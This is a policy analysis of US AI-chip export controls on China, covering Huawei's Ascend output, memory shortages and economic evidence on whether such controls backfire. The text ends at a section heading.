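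Beijing did make exceptions. In 2026, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training models, according to The Information. For inference, where Chinese chips are closer to adequate, officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first. Beijing seems to let in foreign chips only where it lacks a tolerable substitute, and then only a few.

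### China's plans before the controls

China was trying to replace foreign chips with domestic ones, a policy economists call import substitution, long before the US export controls of October 2022. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for the chip industry, usually called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. A second fund followed in 2019 with about 204 billion yuan. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, set a target for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and basic materials by 2025.

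AI chips were part of the effort too. Cambricon was founded in 2016, and Huawei announced its Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the United States restricted Nvidia's sales. So the controls can't have caused China's ambition to make its own AI chips.

The chip controls do seem to have made China's push for chip self-sufficiency more urgent. In 2024 China launched a third Big Fund with 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two combined. But the United States had given China reasons to worry before the chip controls. It cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American parts for three months in 2018, restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 stopped Taiwanese factories from making Huawei's chips. China launched the first fund before any of these measures and the second after the 2018 and 2019 restrictions.

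Beijing has also shown that it will shut out an American chip company when China can do without its products. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips, citing security risks. South Korean and Chinese suppliers could fill most of the gap. Nvidia was much harder to replace at the time, and Beijing took no similar action against it. But the Micron ban was widely seen as retaliation for US chip controls, so it doesn't clearly show what Beijing would have done without them.

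### Would Beijing have shut Nvidia out anyway?

One view is that Beijing would have closed the market even without the US controls, as soon as Huawei and others could supply enough chips. The Big Fund, Made in China 2025 and the preference for Chinese chips in inference all fit this view. The timing fits too, because Beijing tolerated Nvidia while Chinese accelerators were poor and scarce, and turned against it in 2025, when they were getting better. On this view, the controls cost Nvidia a few years of sales in a market it would eventually have lost anyway.

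The other view is that the controls persuaded Beijing that American supply was unreliable. In 2021, six years after China launched Made in China 2025, Chinese companies could still buy as many of Nvidia's best chips as they liked, and by Huang's account Nvidia had almost the whole market. The United States then repeatedly barred chips it had earlier allowed. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that a new American rule might disrupt any data centre built on Nvidia's chips.

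The timing doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, because Chinese chips improved in the same years that American supply became less reliable. The controls may also have contributed to that improvement.

Distrust of American supply explains Beijing's handling of the H200 more easily than the quality of Chinese chips does. If Beijing had only been waiting for a good enough substitute, it would probably have let companies buy H200s freely until Chinese chips could match them. Instead, it kept out hundreds of thousands of chips that its own companies badly wanted and accepted slower AI development, which it had not been willing to do in 2021.

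A defender of the first view can reasonably reply that governments trying to build up an industry often protect it before it is competitive, because its factories need customers in order to improve. In 2021 China had few AI chips to protect, but by 2026 it had an industry worth giving up Nvidia's chips for. Beijing may also have been bargaining, refusing the H200 to press Washington to offer something better, such as Blackwell.

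The reopenings of 2025 and 2026 tested only whether Beijing would accept older chips, in limited numbers, from a government that had already cut it off several times. They therefore don't show whether it would have kept buying if the controls had never interrupted the supply. Probably China would have pushed Nvidia out of state-funded data centres and much of inference eventually, while private companies would have kept buying its chips for training for several more years. If so, the controls brought forward a loss that would partly have happened anyway, and Nvidia is right to blame Washington for some of it.

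Either answer gives only limited support to Nvidia's case for selling more chips to China now. If Beijing always meant to replace Nvidia, American permission to sell will keep the company in the market only a little longer. If the controls destroyed Beijing's trust, another licence that Washington can revoke won't restore it.

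## How much AI computing power can Huawei supply?

In 2026 Huawei will probably make AI chips with the combined arithmetic speed of about 880,000 Nvidia H200s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will make. That is the central estimate of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Under other reasonable assumptions, the share ranges from about 1% to 6%. Huawei's output is growing quickly but can't yet meet Chinese demand, mainly because the company can't get enough high-bandwidth memory.

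Jensen Huang's premise that China already has enough compute depends largely on Huawei. Beijing's decision to keep out most H200s does too, because it makes sense only if Chinese chips can eventually replace them.

### How good are Huawei's chips?

Huawei's current generation, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory, each suited to a different stage of inference. The 950PR, with slower memory, is for prefill, the stage when a language model reads the user's prompt. The model can process many words at once during prefill, so it does a lot of arithmetic each time it loads its weights, and slow memory does little harm. The 950DT is for writing the answer, which needs faster memory because the model produces only one fragment at a time.

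The table compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. Arithmetic speeds are for 8-bit numbers, except that the 910C's figure compares 16-bit speeds because the chip has no built-in 8-bit arithmetic. The Ascend 960 and 970 figures are Huawei's targets.

| Chip | On sale | Arithmetic speed (H200 = 1) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 |
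| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 1 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 2025 | 2.3 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 8.8 | 288 | 22.0 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.8 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 1 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 2 | 288 | 14.4 |

Huawei's 910C has about five times the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's weakened H20. The 950DT has more than three times the H20's speed, and its memory is equally fast. This may be one reason so few Chinese companies ordered H20s when Washington allowed their sale again in 2025.

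The 950DT has only half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200. Ascend chips also tend to achieve less of their theoretical speed than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is less mature. Researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found that Huawei's 910C performed only 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The H100 has the same arithmetic speed as the H200.

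The 950 does arithmetic more slowly than the 910C, which it succeeds. McGuire suspected that Chinese factories were struggling to make good AI chips and that Taiwan's TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's chips, had made most or all of the 910C's processors. Epoch AI gives a similar explanation. Each Ascend chip combines two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and Huawei shrank them from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because smaller dies are easier to make in China.

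### Is the gap closing?

Huawei has sped up its AI chip plans. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, David Wang, announced that the 960DT would go on sale in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT, the version for training, is due three quarters earlier than planned (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

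This makes some of the more pessimistic forecasts for Huawei out of date. The newest Nvidia chips perform best with 4-bit numbers, and on those the B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead to grow to 17.5 times in 2027, when its Rubin chips would be competing with the 950. If the 960DT arrives on time and is twice as fast as the 950, Nvidia's lead will still grow, but only to about nine times.

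Huawei will struggle to do better because it can't fit many more transistors into the same area. It plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, but the move to a denser manufacturing process will add only about 20%. The rest has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Nvidia can enlarge its packages too, and it starts with about twice as many transistors per square millimetre.

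### From silicon to finished chip

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's processors. Export controls prevent China from getting the best lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits onto silicon. SMIC has to use an older type and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and more prone to error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

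Defects are the next problem. A factory prints many dies on a silicon wafer, and a flaw in the wrong place can ruin a die. If flaws are spread evenly, the share of good dies, called the yield, falls exponentially as the dies get bigger. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70% for a phone processor of 137 square millimetres would yield only 12% for a die of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that a factory can print. By the same formula, it would yield about 18% for the 910C's dies and 35% for the 950's. SMIC's real yields are not public, but the example shows why Huawei would accept a smaller, slower processor.

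Until recently Huawei didn't need many dies from SMIC because it had obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC despite the controls, enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs. In September 2025 *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that this stock would run out within nine months. But it also forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity by then, with at least 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced processes in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Ascend would need at most 20,000.

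A rough calculation supports this. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies the size of the 950's. At a 35% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would give about a million good dies a month, enough for 6 million chips a year. Huawei will make about a quarter that many in 2026, so either SMIC gives it far fewer wafers or something else is limiting production.

### Why memory is the bottleneck

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three companies, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make nearly all of it, and US rules have stopped them from selling it separately to China since the end of 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks in the months before the ban, and each Huawei 910C chip uses eight. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile and will use it up in 2026.

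Chinese memory makers are only starting to fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT, the largest, and the smaller XMC will supply enough HBM in 2026 for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, but even that may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume by late November, and Huawei hasn't revealed who makes the memory it sells under its own name.

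The consultancy Futurum is more optimistic about China. Its *Escape Velocity* puts Chinese HBM only one generation behind, with CXMT shipping an equivalent of the South Koreans' 2024 product in 2026. Even if that is right about the technology, Huawei could still be short of HBM, because producing millions of units can take much longer than developing a good product.

Huawei has partly worked around the HBM shortage. The 950PR probably uses a slower memory similar to the kind in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. About half of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 will be 950PRs. This lets Huawei produce far more chips than its HBM supply alone would allow, but the 950PRs are poorly suited to writing answers.

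Several reports from the second half of 2026 point to a severe shortage:

- The 910C had sold out in China by August, and Chinese chips still couldn't fully replace the H200, according to Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*.
- Huawei and its rivals raised prices sharply because HBM had become so expensive, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). The 950DT now costs more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, after rising by 20% to 50% in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026).
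- Huawei has told customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relayed this from The Information, which relied on unnamed sources. A broker in Shenzhen said that the price of one unit of HBM had risen in a year from several hundred dollars to about $4,000.

If the last report is right, Huawei's most important chip for 2027 depends on foreign memory that no one may legally sell to the company.

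Higher prices also weaken one of Ascend's selling points, memory speed per dollar. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, which made it equal to a $40,000 B300 on this measure. At $37,000, the 950DT offers about half as much memory speed per dollar as the B300, unless the B300's price has risen too.

Huang's claim in April 2026 that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips was only a mild exaggeration. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Production in 2026 should bring the total well above 2 million. His claim that Huawei had plenty of memory looks wrong, because Huawei has asked customers to supply their own.

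### Why production estimates differ

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes. Wang said in September that it had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems of many linked chips, to more than 370 customers, but not how many chips were in each. If all were the 384-chip type Huawei introduced in 2025, they would contain about 400,000 chips.

Outside estimates vary a lot, even for 2025, which is over.

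| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | How it was made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | – | – | Official figure for all Chinese AI chips, method unpublished |
| Bloomberg's sources, September 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends | – | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 805,000 | About 300,000 | – | Supplies of dies and memory |
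| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | High end of public estimates for 2025, then assumed growth |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | Double the median case |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – | Each source of memory, added up |

Some of these figures differ because they count different things. Bloomberg's figures, in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, cover one model in one place and dies in another. 1.6 million dies make only 800,000 two-die chips. The Commerce Department may have left out chips with Taiwanese processors, since it was describing what China could make. McGuire also cites SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but SemiAnalysis forecast about 300,000 for 2026, after the imported memory ran out.

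The disagreement about 2026 is more interesting, because SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both think that memory is the bottleneck, yet Epoch AI's estimate is five times as high. Epoch AI adds up four kinds of chip:

- 750,000 950PRs, which don't need HBM
- 430,000 910Cs, using what remains of the foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM

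The 950PRs account for more than half of the gap between the two forecasts. Epoch AI also had later information, and its total matches the 1.5 million that Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore probably the best available, although its smuggling figures are speculative and the Chinese HBM may arrive late.

The figures for 2027 are much less well supported. McGuire based his on assumptions about growth rather than a model of what Huawei can get, and he made them before Huawei brought the 960 forward. Once the stockpile is gone, output will depend on how fast CXMT expands, how much memory smugglers bring in and how many chips Huawei can sell without HBM.

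### Turning Huawei's chips into Nvidia's

Comparing the number of chips overstates Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would be about a quarter of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. A fairer comparison converts both totals into the equivalent number of a single type of chip. Epoch AI uses the H100, but the H200 gives the same result because it has the same arithmetic speed.

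Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950s, counting both versions, each have about 0.505 times the computing power of an Nvidia H200, so together they equal 540,000 H200s. Its 430,000 910Cs, at about 0.79 of an H200 each, add another 340,000, for a total of 880,000. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, mostly Blackwells and Rubins, equal about 23 million H200s. Huawei's total is therefore 3.8% of Nvidia's.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps Nvidia's output the same.

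| Assumption | Huawei's output in H200s | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's central estimate | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| All Ascends fall as far short of their paper speed as DeepSeek found for the 910C | 670,000 | 2.9% |
| Huawei has no foreign memory | 500,000 | 2.2% |
| Huawei makes only chips with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 0.5% |
| Huawei makes only 300,000 chips, all 910Cs, as in SemiAnalysis's forecast | 240,000 | 1.0% |
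| Huawei makes 2 million chips, half of them 910Cs, as in McGuire's high case | 1.3 million | 5.6% |

Huawei's share is also larger when measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic speed. By that measure, its 1.5 million chips equal nearly 6% of Nvidia's output, because Ascend's memory is closer to Nvidia's than its processors are. Memory speed is arguably the better measure for generating answers with AI models, though not for training them.

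None of these changes brings Huawei anywhere near Nvidia. But Nvidia sells to the whole world, and Huawei could in principle satisfy China with a small fraction of Nvidia's output, so Chinese demand is the more useful comparison for Huang's argument. Chinese companies asked Washington for 3.4 million American chips, presumably mostly H200s, and Huawei's whole output for 2026 equals about a quarter of that. Even if the companies asked for twice what they needed, Huawei would be well short.

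Cambricon and other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI compute, so including the others would bring the Chinese total to the equivalent of about 1.1 million H200s, or nearly 5% of Nvidia's output. These companies compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM, so an increase in one company's output would be partly offset by a decrease in the others'.

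### Could Huawei catch up by 2030?

Memory should become less scarce. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output would then equal about a million H200s a year using only Chinese HBM. That is eight times as much as Chinese HBM will support in 2026, but only 1% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. By then, Huawei's weaker processors would limit it almost as much as the lack of memory.

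Smuggling wouldn't change this much. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion.

Epoch AI's rough estimate for 2030 is more favourable to Huang. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H200s that year. This is less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028, but more than half of what it will make in 2026. Chinese developers would have plenty of computing power by today's standards, though perhaps not by the standards of 2030.

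Huawei also plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This gets around SMIC's difficulty in printing smaller transistors, and export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. Huawei is trying the technique on phone chips first, but AI chips are much harder to stack because they are large and run hot. It doesn't expect a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia's stacked chips, made on a much denser process, should arrive in 2028.

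### Can cheap electricity make up for weaker chips?

Huang argues that China has so much energy that it can link many older chips. Huawei has shown that the linking works. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, whereas Nvidia's standard Blackwell system joins 72 chips in one rack. The Huawei system is about 1.7 times as fast at arithmetic as Nvidia's first Blackwell rack, but it draws roughly 560 kilowatts instead of 145. It therefore uses more than twice as much electricity for the same amount of arithmetic.

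Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is designed to link 8,192 chips. It will use 128 racks and take up 1,000 square metres, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*. On paper, about 17 racks of Nvidia's B300 chips match its speed at 4-bit arithmetic.

Whether Huawei's system can match Nvidia's in practice is harder to judge. Every chip in an Nvidia rack can exchange data with any other chip in the rack at full speed. Huawei can't do this with thousands of chips, so it connects them in layers: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod, and eight pods in the full system. Data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. This matters less when software can keep most of the traffic between nearby chips.

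Some popular models suit such a system well. A "mixture of experts" model consists of many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each word. Huawei can spread the parts over many chips, so each chip stores and computes less, and the messages between chips are small. Huawei hasn't published measurements that show how well its largest systems run work that suits them less well.

A Chinese company can probably accept the extra electricity bill, but the supply of memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. If all 1.5 million of Huawei's chips for 2026 drew as much power as those in a CloudMatrix, including their share of the networking, they would need about 2.2 gigawatts. China adds several hundred gigawatts of generating capacity a year, so it could power many times more Ascends than Huawei can make.

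Linking weaker chips makes the memory shortage worse because each chip needs its own memory. Nvidia's 2026 chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Ascends with Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI expects that advantage to reach ninefold by 2028. A company that replaces a few fast chips with many slow ones can do without the advanced manufacturing it can't get, but it needs more memory, which is also scarce.

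Huawei's chip output limits how many large clusters it can build. Wang said that Huawei's "superclusters" could support up to a million processors, but building one that size would take two-thirds of the chips Huawei will make in 2026. McGuire calculated that even in his high estimate, Huawei could make only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its much smaller rack systems.

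Huang's confidence may come from Nvidia's own experience. He told Patel that energy shortages took longer to fix than chip shortages, and that the industry could double its supply of the most advanced lithography machines within a few years, because "once you can build one, you can build ten". That may be true for TSMC, which can buy the machines, but SMIC can't, and Chinese versions probably won't be ready until after 2030.

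Cheap energy does help China in a smaller way. An American data centre short of power has good reason to replace old chips with more efficient ones, while a Chinese operator can keep the old ones running and add new ones. Over several years this would give China more working compute than its annual production suggests.

### Has Huawei sold many AI chips abroad?

Huang predicts that Chinese AI hardware will spread around the world as Huawei's 5G equipment did, but there is little sign of it so far. Huawei leads a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad, but in September 2026 it was still "exploring" markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Wang didn't say whether any of his 370 supernode customers were foreign, and no public figure exists for Ascend sales outside China.

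In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data centre abroad with a large cluster of AI chips. For comparison, the United States planned to sell the United Arab Emirates 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips that year. McGuire estimated that these had half as much processing power as all the AI chips Huawei made in China in 2025.

The shortage at home explains much of this. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei would have to divert chips from customers like DeepSeek to supply a large foreign project, and it can already charge Chinese buyers high prices.

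Beijing might still want some exports for political reasons, or to get foreign developers used to Chinese software. A few tens of thousands of chips could matter to a small country without taking much from China's own supply. But Huawei can't repeat its 5G success with exports that small. If it becomes a serious exporter, that will probably happen late in the decade, after Chinese factories have learned to make far more memory.

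## Do export controls speed up the rivals they are meant to hold back?

Export controls give companies in the target country more customers and a stronger reason to do their own research, but they can also take away the tools and parts those companies need. Research on earlier US controls has found both effects. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on whether the target can still get what it needs to make the restricted product. The chip controls have brought Huawei eager customers but little extra output, because it already sells all the AI chips it can make. Protection from foreign competition will matter more if Chinese factories overcome the controls on chipmaking equipment, perhaps around 2030.

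### How a ban on exports can help its target

For Huawei, a US ban on selling Nvidia chips to China works much like a very high Chinese tariff on them. It removes a better competitor, so Huawei can sell more chips and charge more for each. The added revenue pays for research, and Huawei's suppliers learn to make chips with fewer defects as they produce more of them.

Economists call this last effect learning by doing. Unit costs often fall by a roughly constant percentage each time a producer doubles the total number of units it has made. If that percentage is 20%, a company's unit costs are 20% lower after 2 million chips than after 1 million, and 36% lower after 4 million. A few years of guaranteed sales can therefore leave a company competitive even after the protection ends.

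CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* identifies guaranteed customers as the main benefit of the controls to Chinese chipmakers. Beijing had pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign ones were better. Once those companies feared losing their foreign supply, they had their own reasons to buy Chinese chips.

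Equipment controls have the opposite effect, because they limit how many chips the target country can make and how good they are. Suppose Huawei can make 1.5 million chips a year. If customers would buy 1 million chips from Huawei when Nvidia is in the market and 3 million when it isn't, a chip ban raises Huawei's sales by half a million. If they would buy 2 million even with Nvidia there, the ban adds no sales, though it may raise prices. Suppose equipment controls then cut Huawei's capacity to 800,000. In both cases, Huawei sells fewer chips than it would have with no controls at all. Chip controls are therefore much more likely to backfire on their own than alongside equipment controls that work.

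Controls on chipmaking equipment also protect Chinese toolmakers. According to CSIS, their share of China's equipment market was 10–15% before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Government spending was rising at the same time, so the controls can't explain all of the increase, and CSIS thinks the gains were probably in tools for older kinds of chip. It also accepts that the equipment controls have, for now, kept China from producing chips beyond the 7-nanometre generation.

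At first, US controls on chipmaking equipment did much less than intended because China bought more from other countries. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) compares exports of restricted products to China with exports of other products and exports to other countries, using monthly data up to August 2024. It finds that non-US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year, and that the EU's more than doubled. Part of the rise was stockpiling by Chinese companies that expected Dutch and Japanese restrictions, and the trade data don't separate advanced machines from basic ones. Still, the United States had meant to restrict both chips and the equipment to make them, and for a couple of years its policy was closer to restricting chips alone.

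Bonnet and colleagues also estimated that US chip exports to China fell by 21–36%, about as much as an export tax of 4–7% would have cut them. The equivalent tax is low because the trade categories include many ordinary chips that Washington never restricted. For the best AI chips, the controls gave Chinese chipmakers close to total protection from US competition.

### What happened to Chinese companies after earlier controls

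The best evidence that controls stimulate innovation comes from a 2007 US rule on exports that might help China's military. The US government first proposed to cover 77 product categories, then dropped 18. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used data from before and after the rule to compare Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with those that had imported only the dropped ones.

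The companies that lost access raised their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, relative to the comparison group. Their imports of the controlled products from all countries fell by more than half, so they didn't simply switch to other foreign suppliers. Their sales fell by 3.4%.

Chinese suppliers of the controlled products are in a situation closer to Huawei's. Their patent applications in the restricted technologies rose by 361%, but from such a low base that the increase is weaker support for Nvidia's argument than it looks. The average supplier gained only 0.07 applications a year, or about 90 a year across all 1,321 suppliers in the study. Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule, so they may have counted some companies that became suppliers because they had innovated successfully.

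Studies of the US government's Entity List give less support to the backfire argument. The list names foreign organisations that American companies can't supply without a licence. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared the patents of 182 listed Chinese companies with those of similar unlisted companies. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when adjusted for quality, as measured by citations in later patents. Companies that had worked with American inventors accounted for the whole decline.

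*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing also cut revenue by 58% and employment by 33% at 149 companies. The study could include only companies that kept reporting their finances for at least three years, so the true damage may be worse. However, earlier research it cites found that listed companies replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese and other foreign ones.

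Studies conflict on whether listing raises a company's research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that listing raised research intensity by about 17%, with little or no benefit to innovation output. But research intensity is a ratio, which also rises when a company shrinks. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, examined amounts rather than ratios for 2015 to 2022 and found that listed companies lost assets without significantly raising their research spending. The most strictly sanctioned companies received more government subsidies.

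Some studies of companies on China's stock exchanges are more favourable to Nvidia's argument. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found that, between 2017 and 2022, patents and research spending both rose after companies were put on the Entity List. Yu, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, found harm in the short run but more research in the long run. This difference over time may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

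Two of the better studies suggest that controls help companies that can make a substitute for the restricted product. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents among Chinese companies in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, and Liu and colleagues found much the same for suppliers. Huawei can make substitutes for Nvidia's restricted chips, but it is itself on the Entity List, and its factories are customers for the restricted equipment.

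### More patents or better chips?

None of these studies measured whether Chinese products improved. A patent can protect a breakthrough or a trivial change, and Liu and colleagues counted "utility" patents, a Chinese category with lower standards, which Cao and colleagues left out. Liu and colleagues found that patents held to stricter standards also rose, but they left open whether the extra innovation led to lasting technological progress.

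Huawei's higher research spending has not always produced faster chips. The spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the year before the United States put the company on its Entity List, to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang. Yet Huawei's new Ascend 950 is slower at arithmetic than the 910C, probably because production moved from Taiwanese factories to Chinese ones. The chip might have been even worse without the extra research, but Huawei still couldn't buy the chipmaking machines it lacked.

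Controls may also slow the spread of knowledge. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12–40% in the restricted fields. This is weak evidence, because Chinese engineers can read patents filed in the United States.

Chinese innovation is also becoming more self-reliant, according to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), which linked 6.4 million Chinese patents to research papers through the scientific phrases they share. But Cao and colleagues found that Chinese patent applications had already grown from fewer than 140,000 a year in the 1990s to nearly 1.6 million in 2022. Because this growth began before the chip controls, anyone who credits the controls with China's recent progress has to show that they sped it up.

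### When China restricted rare earths

The clearest modern case of export restrictions backfiring is China's 2010 limits on rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in magnets, lighting and electronics. China imposed the limits after a territorial dispute with Japan, and prices abroad rose 10- to 45-fold.

Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, found that companies outside China responded to its rare-earth restrictions by learning to use less of these metals, or none. The most exposed industries built up a 7.4% larger stock of rare-earth patents, according to NDTV's *Harvard Study Says China's Rare Earth Restrictions Drive Innovation Abroad*. These industries' exports also grew faster than other industries' exports in the same countries.

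In their model, the restrictions hurt foreign users as long as technology stays the same. They backfire later if the restricted input is hard to replace, which makes using it more efficiently very profitable, and if the resulting improvements outweigh the input's higher price. In AI, the equivalent would be Chinese developers learning to train good models on fewer chips.

Nvidia's argument is mostly that export controls give rise to a rival that makes the restricted product. The rare-earth case suggests otherwise. China's restrictions led its customers to use rare earths more sparingly, but they didn't create another producer able to displace it. China still controls about 60% of the mining and 90% of the processing.

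A case from the Napoleonic Wars fits Nvidia's argument better. Liu and colleagues cite research by the economist Réka Juhász on the blockade that cut France off from British trade. French regions with more protection from British competition adopted mechanised cotton spinning faster, and the benefits lasted. But a French workshop could copy a spinning machine far more easily than a Chinese factory can copy an advanced lithography machine.

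### What happened to America's telecoms companies?

Huang's 5G comparison implies that the United States could end up without a leading maker of AI hardware, as it did in telecoms. Huawei used a huge home market and generous state credit to become the world's largest telecoms equipment maker, but US export controls contributed very little to its rise.

Lucent, the main American manufacturer of telecoms equipment, collapsed before Huawei was a major competitor abroad. Lucent had lent customers money to buy its equipment, and many couldn't repay it after the telecoms bubble burst in 2000 and 2001. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. American manufacturers had also invested heavily in CDMA, a mobile standard that was less popular worldwide than Europe's GSM. Motorola sold most of its network business to a European company in 2011.

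Lucent and Motorola had made and sold equipment in China for years. If anything, their experience suggests that access to the Chinese market doesn't stop a Chinese rival from growing. Huang is right that a company can use scale at home to win customers abroad, but the Chinese government can provide that scale whatever the US government does.

### Did export rules cost America the satellite market?

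The satellite industry is a better example of controls hurting the country that imposed them. In 1999 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons, after two American companies were accused of passing sensitive know-how to China while investigating failed rocket launches. The rules also covered sales to allies, and even technical discussions with a foreign customer could require a licence.

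European manufacturers took advantage by offering satellites without any controlled American parts. A Chinese rocket launched one, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. American companies' share of the world market fell from about three-quarters in the late 1990s to half or less within a decade, although estimates vary with the years chosen and whether they count orders or revenue.

It is disputed how much of this loss the rules caused. The telecoms crash reduced orders soon after the rules took effect, and European companies were already becoming stronger. The industry sold only about 20 large communications satellites a year, so a few contracts could change market shares a lot. The American manufacturer Space Systems/Loral was again among the leading sellers by about 2010, several years before Washington relaxed the rules. American companies probably lost sales because of the rules, particularly to customers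 who feared delays, but the rules don't explain the whole decline.

The main winners from US export controls on satellites were European companies that could already make satellites of similar quality, not the Chinese companies Congress was worried about. No company outside the United States makes chips comparable to Nvidia's today, so a Chinese buyer who can't get Nvidia's best chips has to accept something worse.

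Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, prefers the example of encryption. The United States also treated encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, until businesses and campaigners forced it to relax the controls in the 1990s. Mueller is right that those controls did little good, but encryption is mostly mathematics and software, so foreign programmers could write their own without the factories that chips require.

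### A rival that lost its tools

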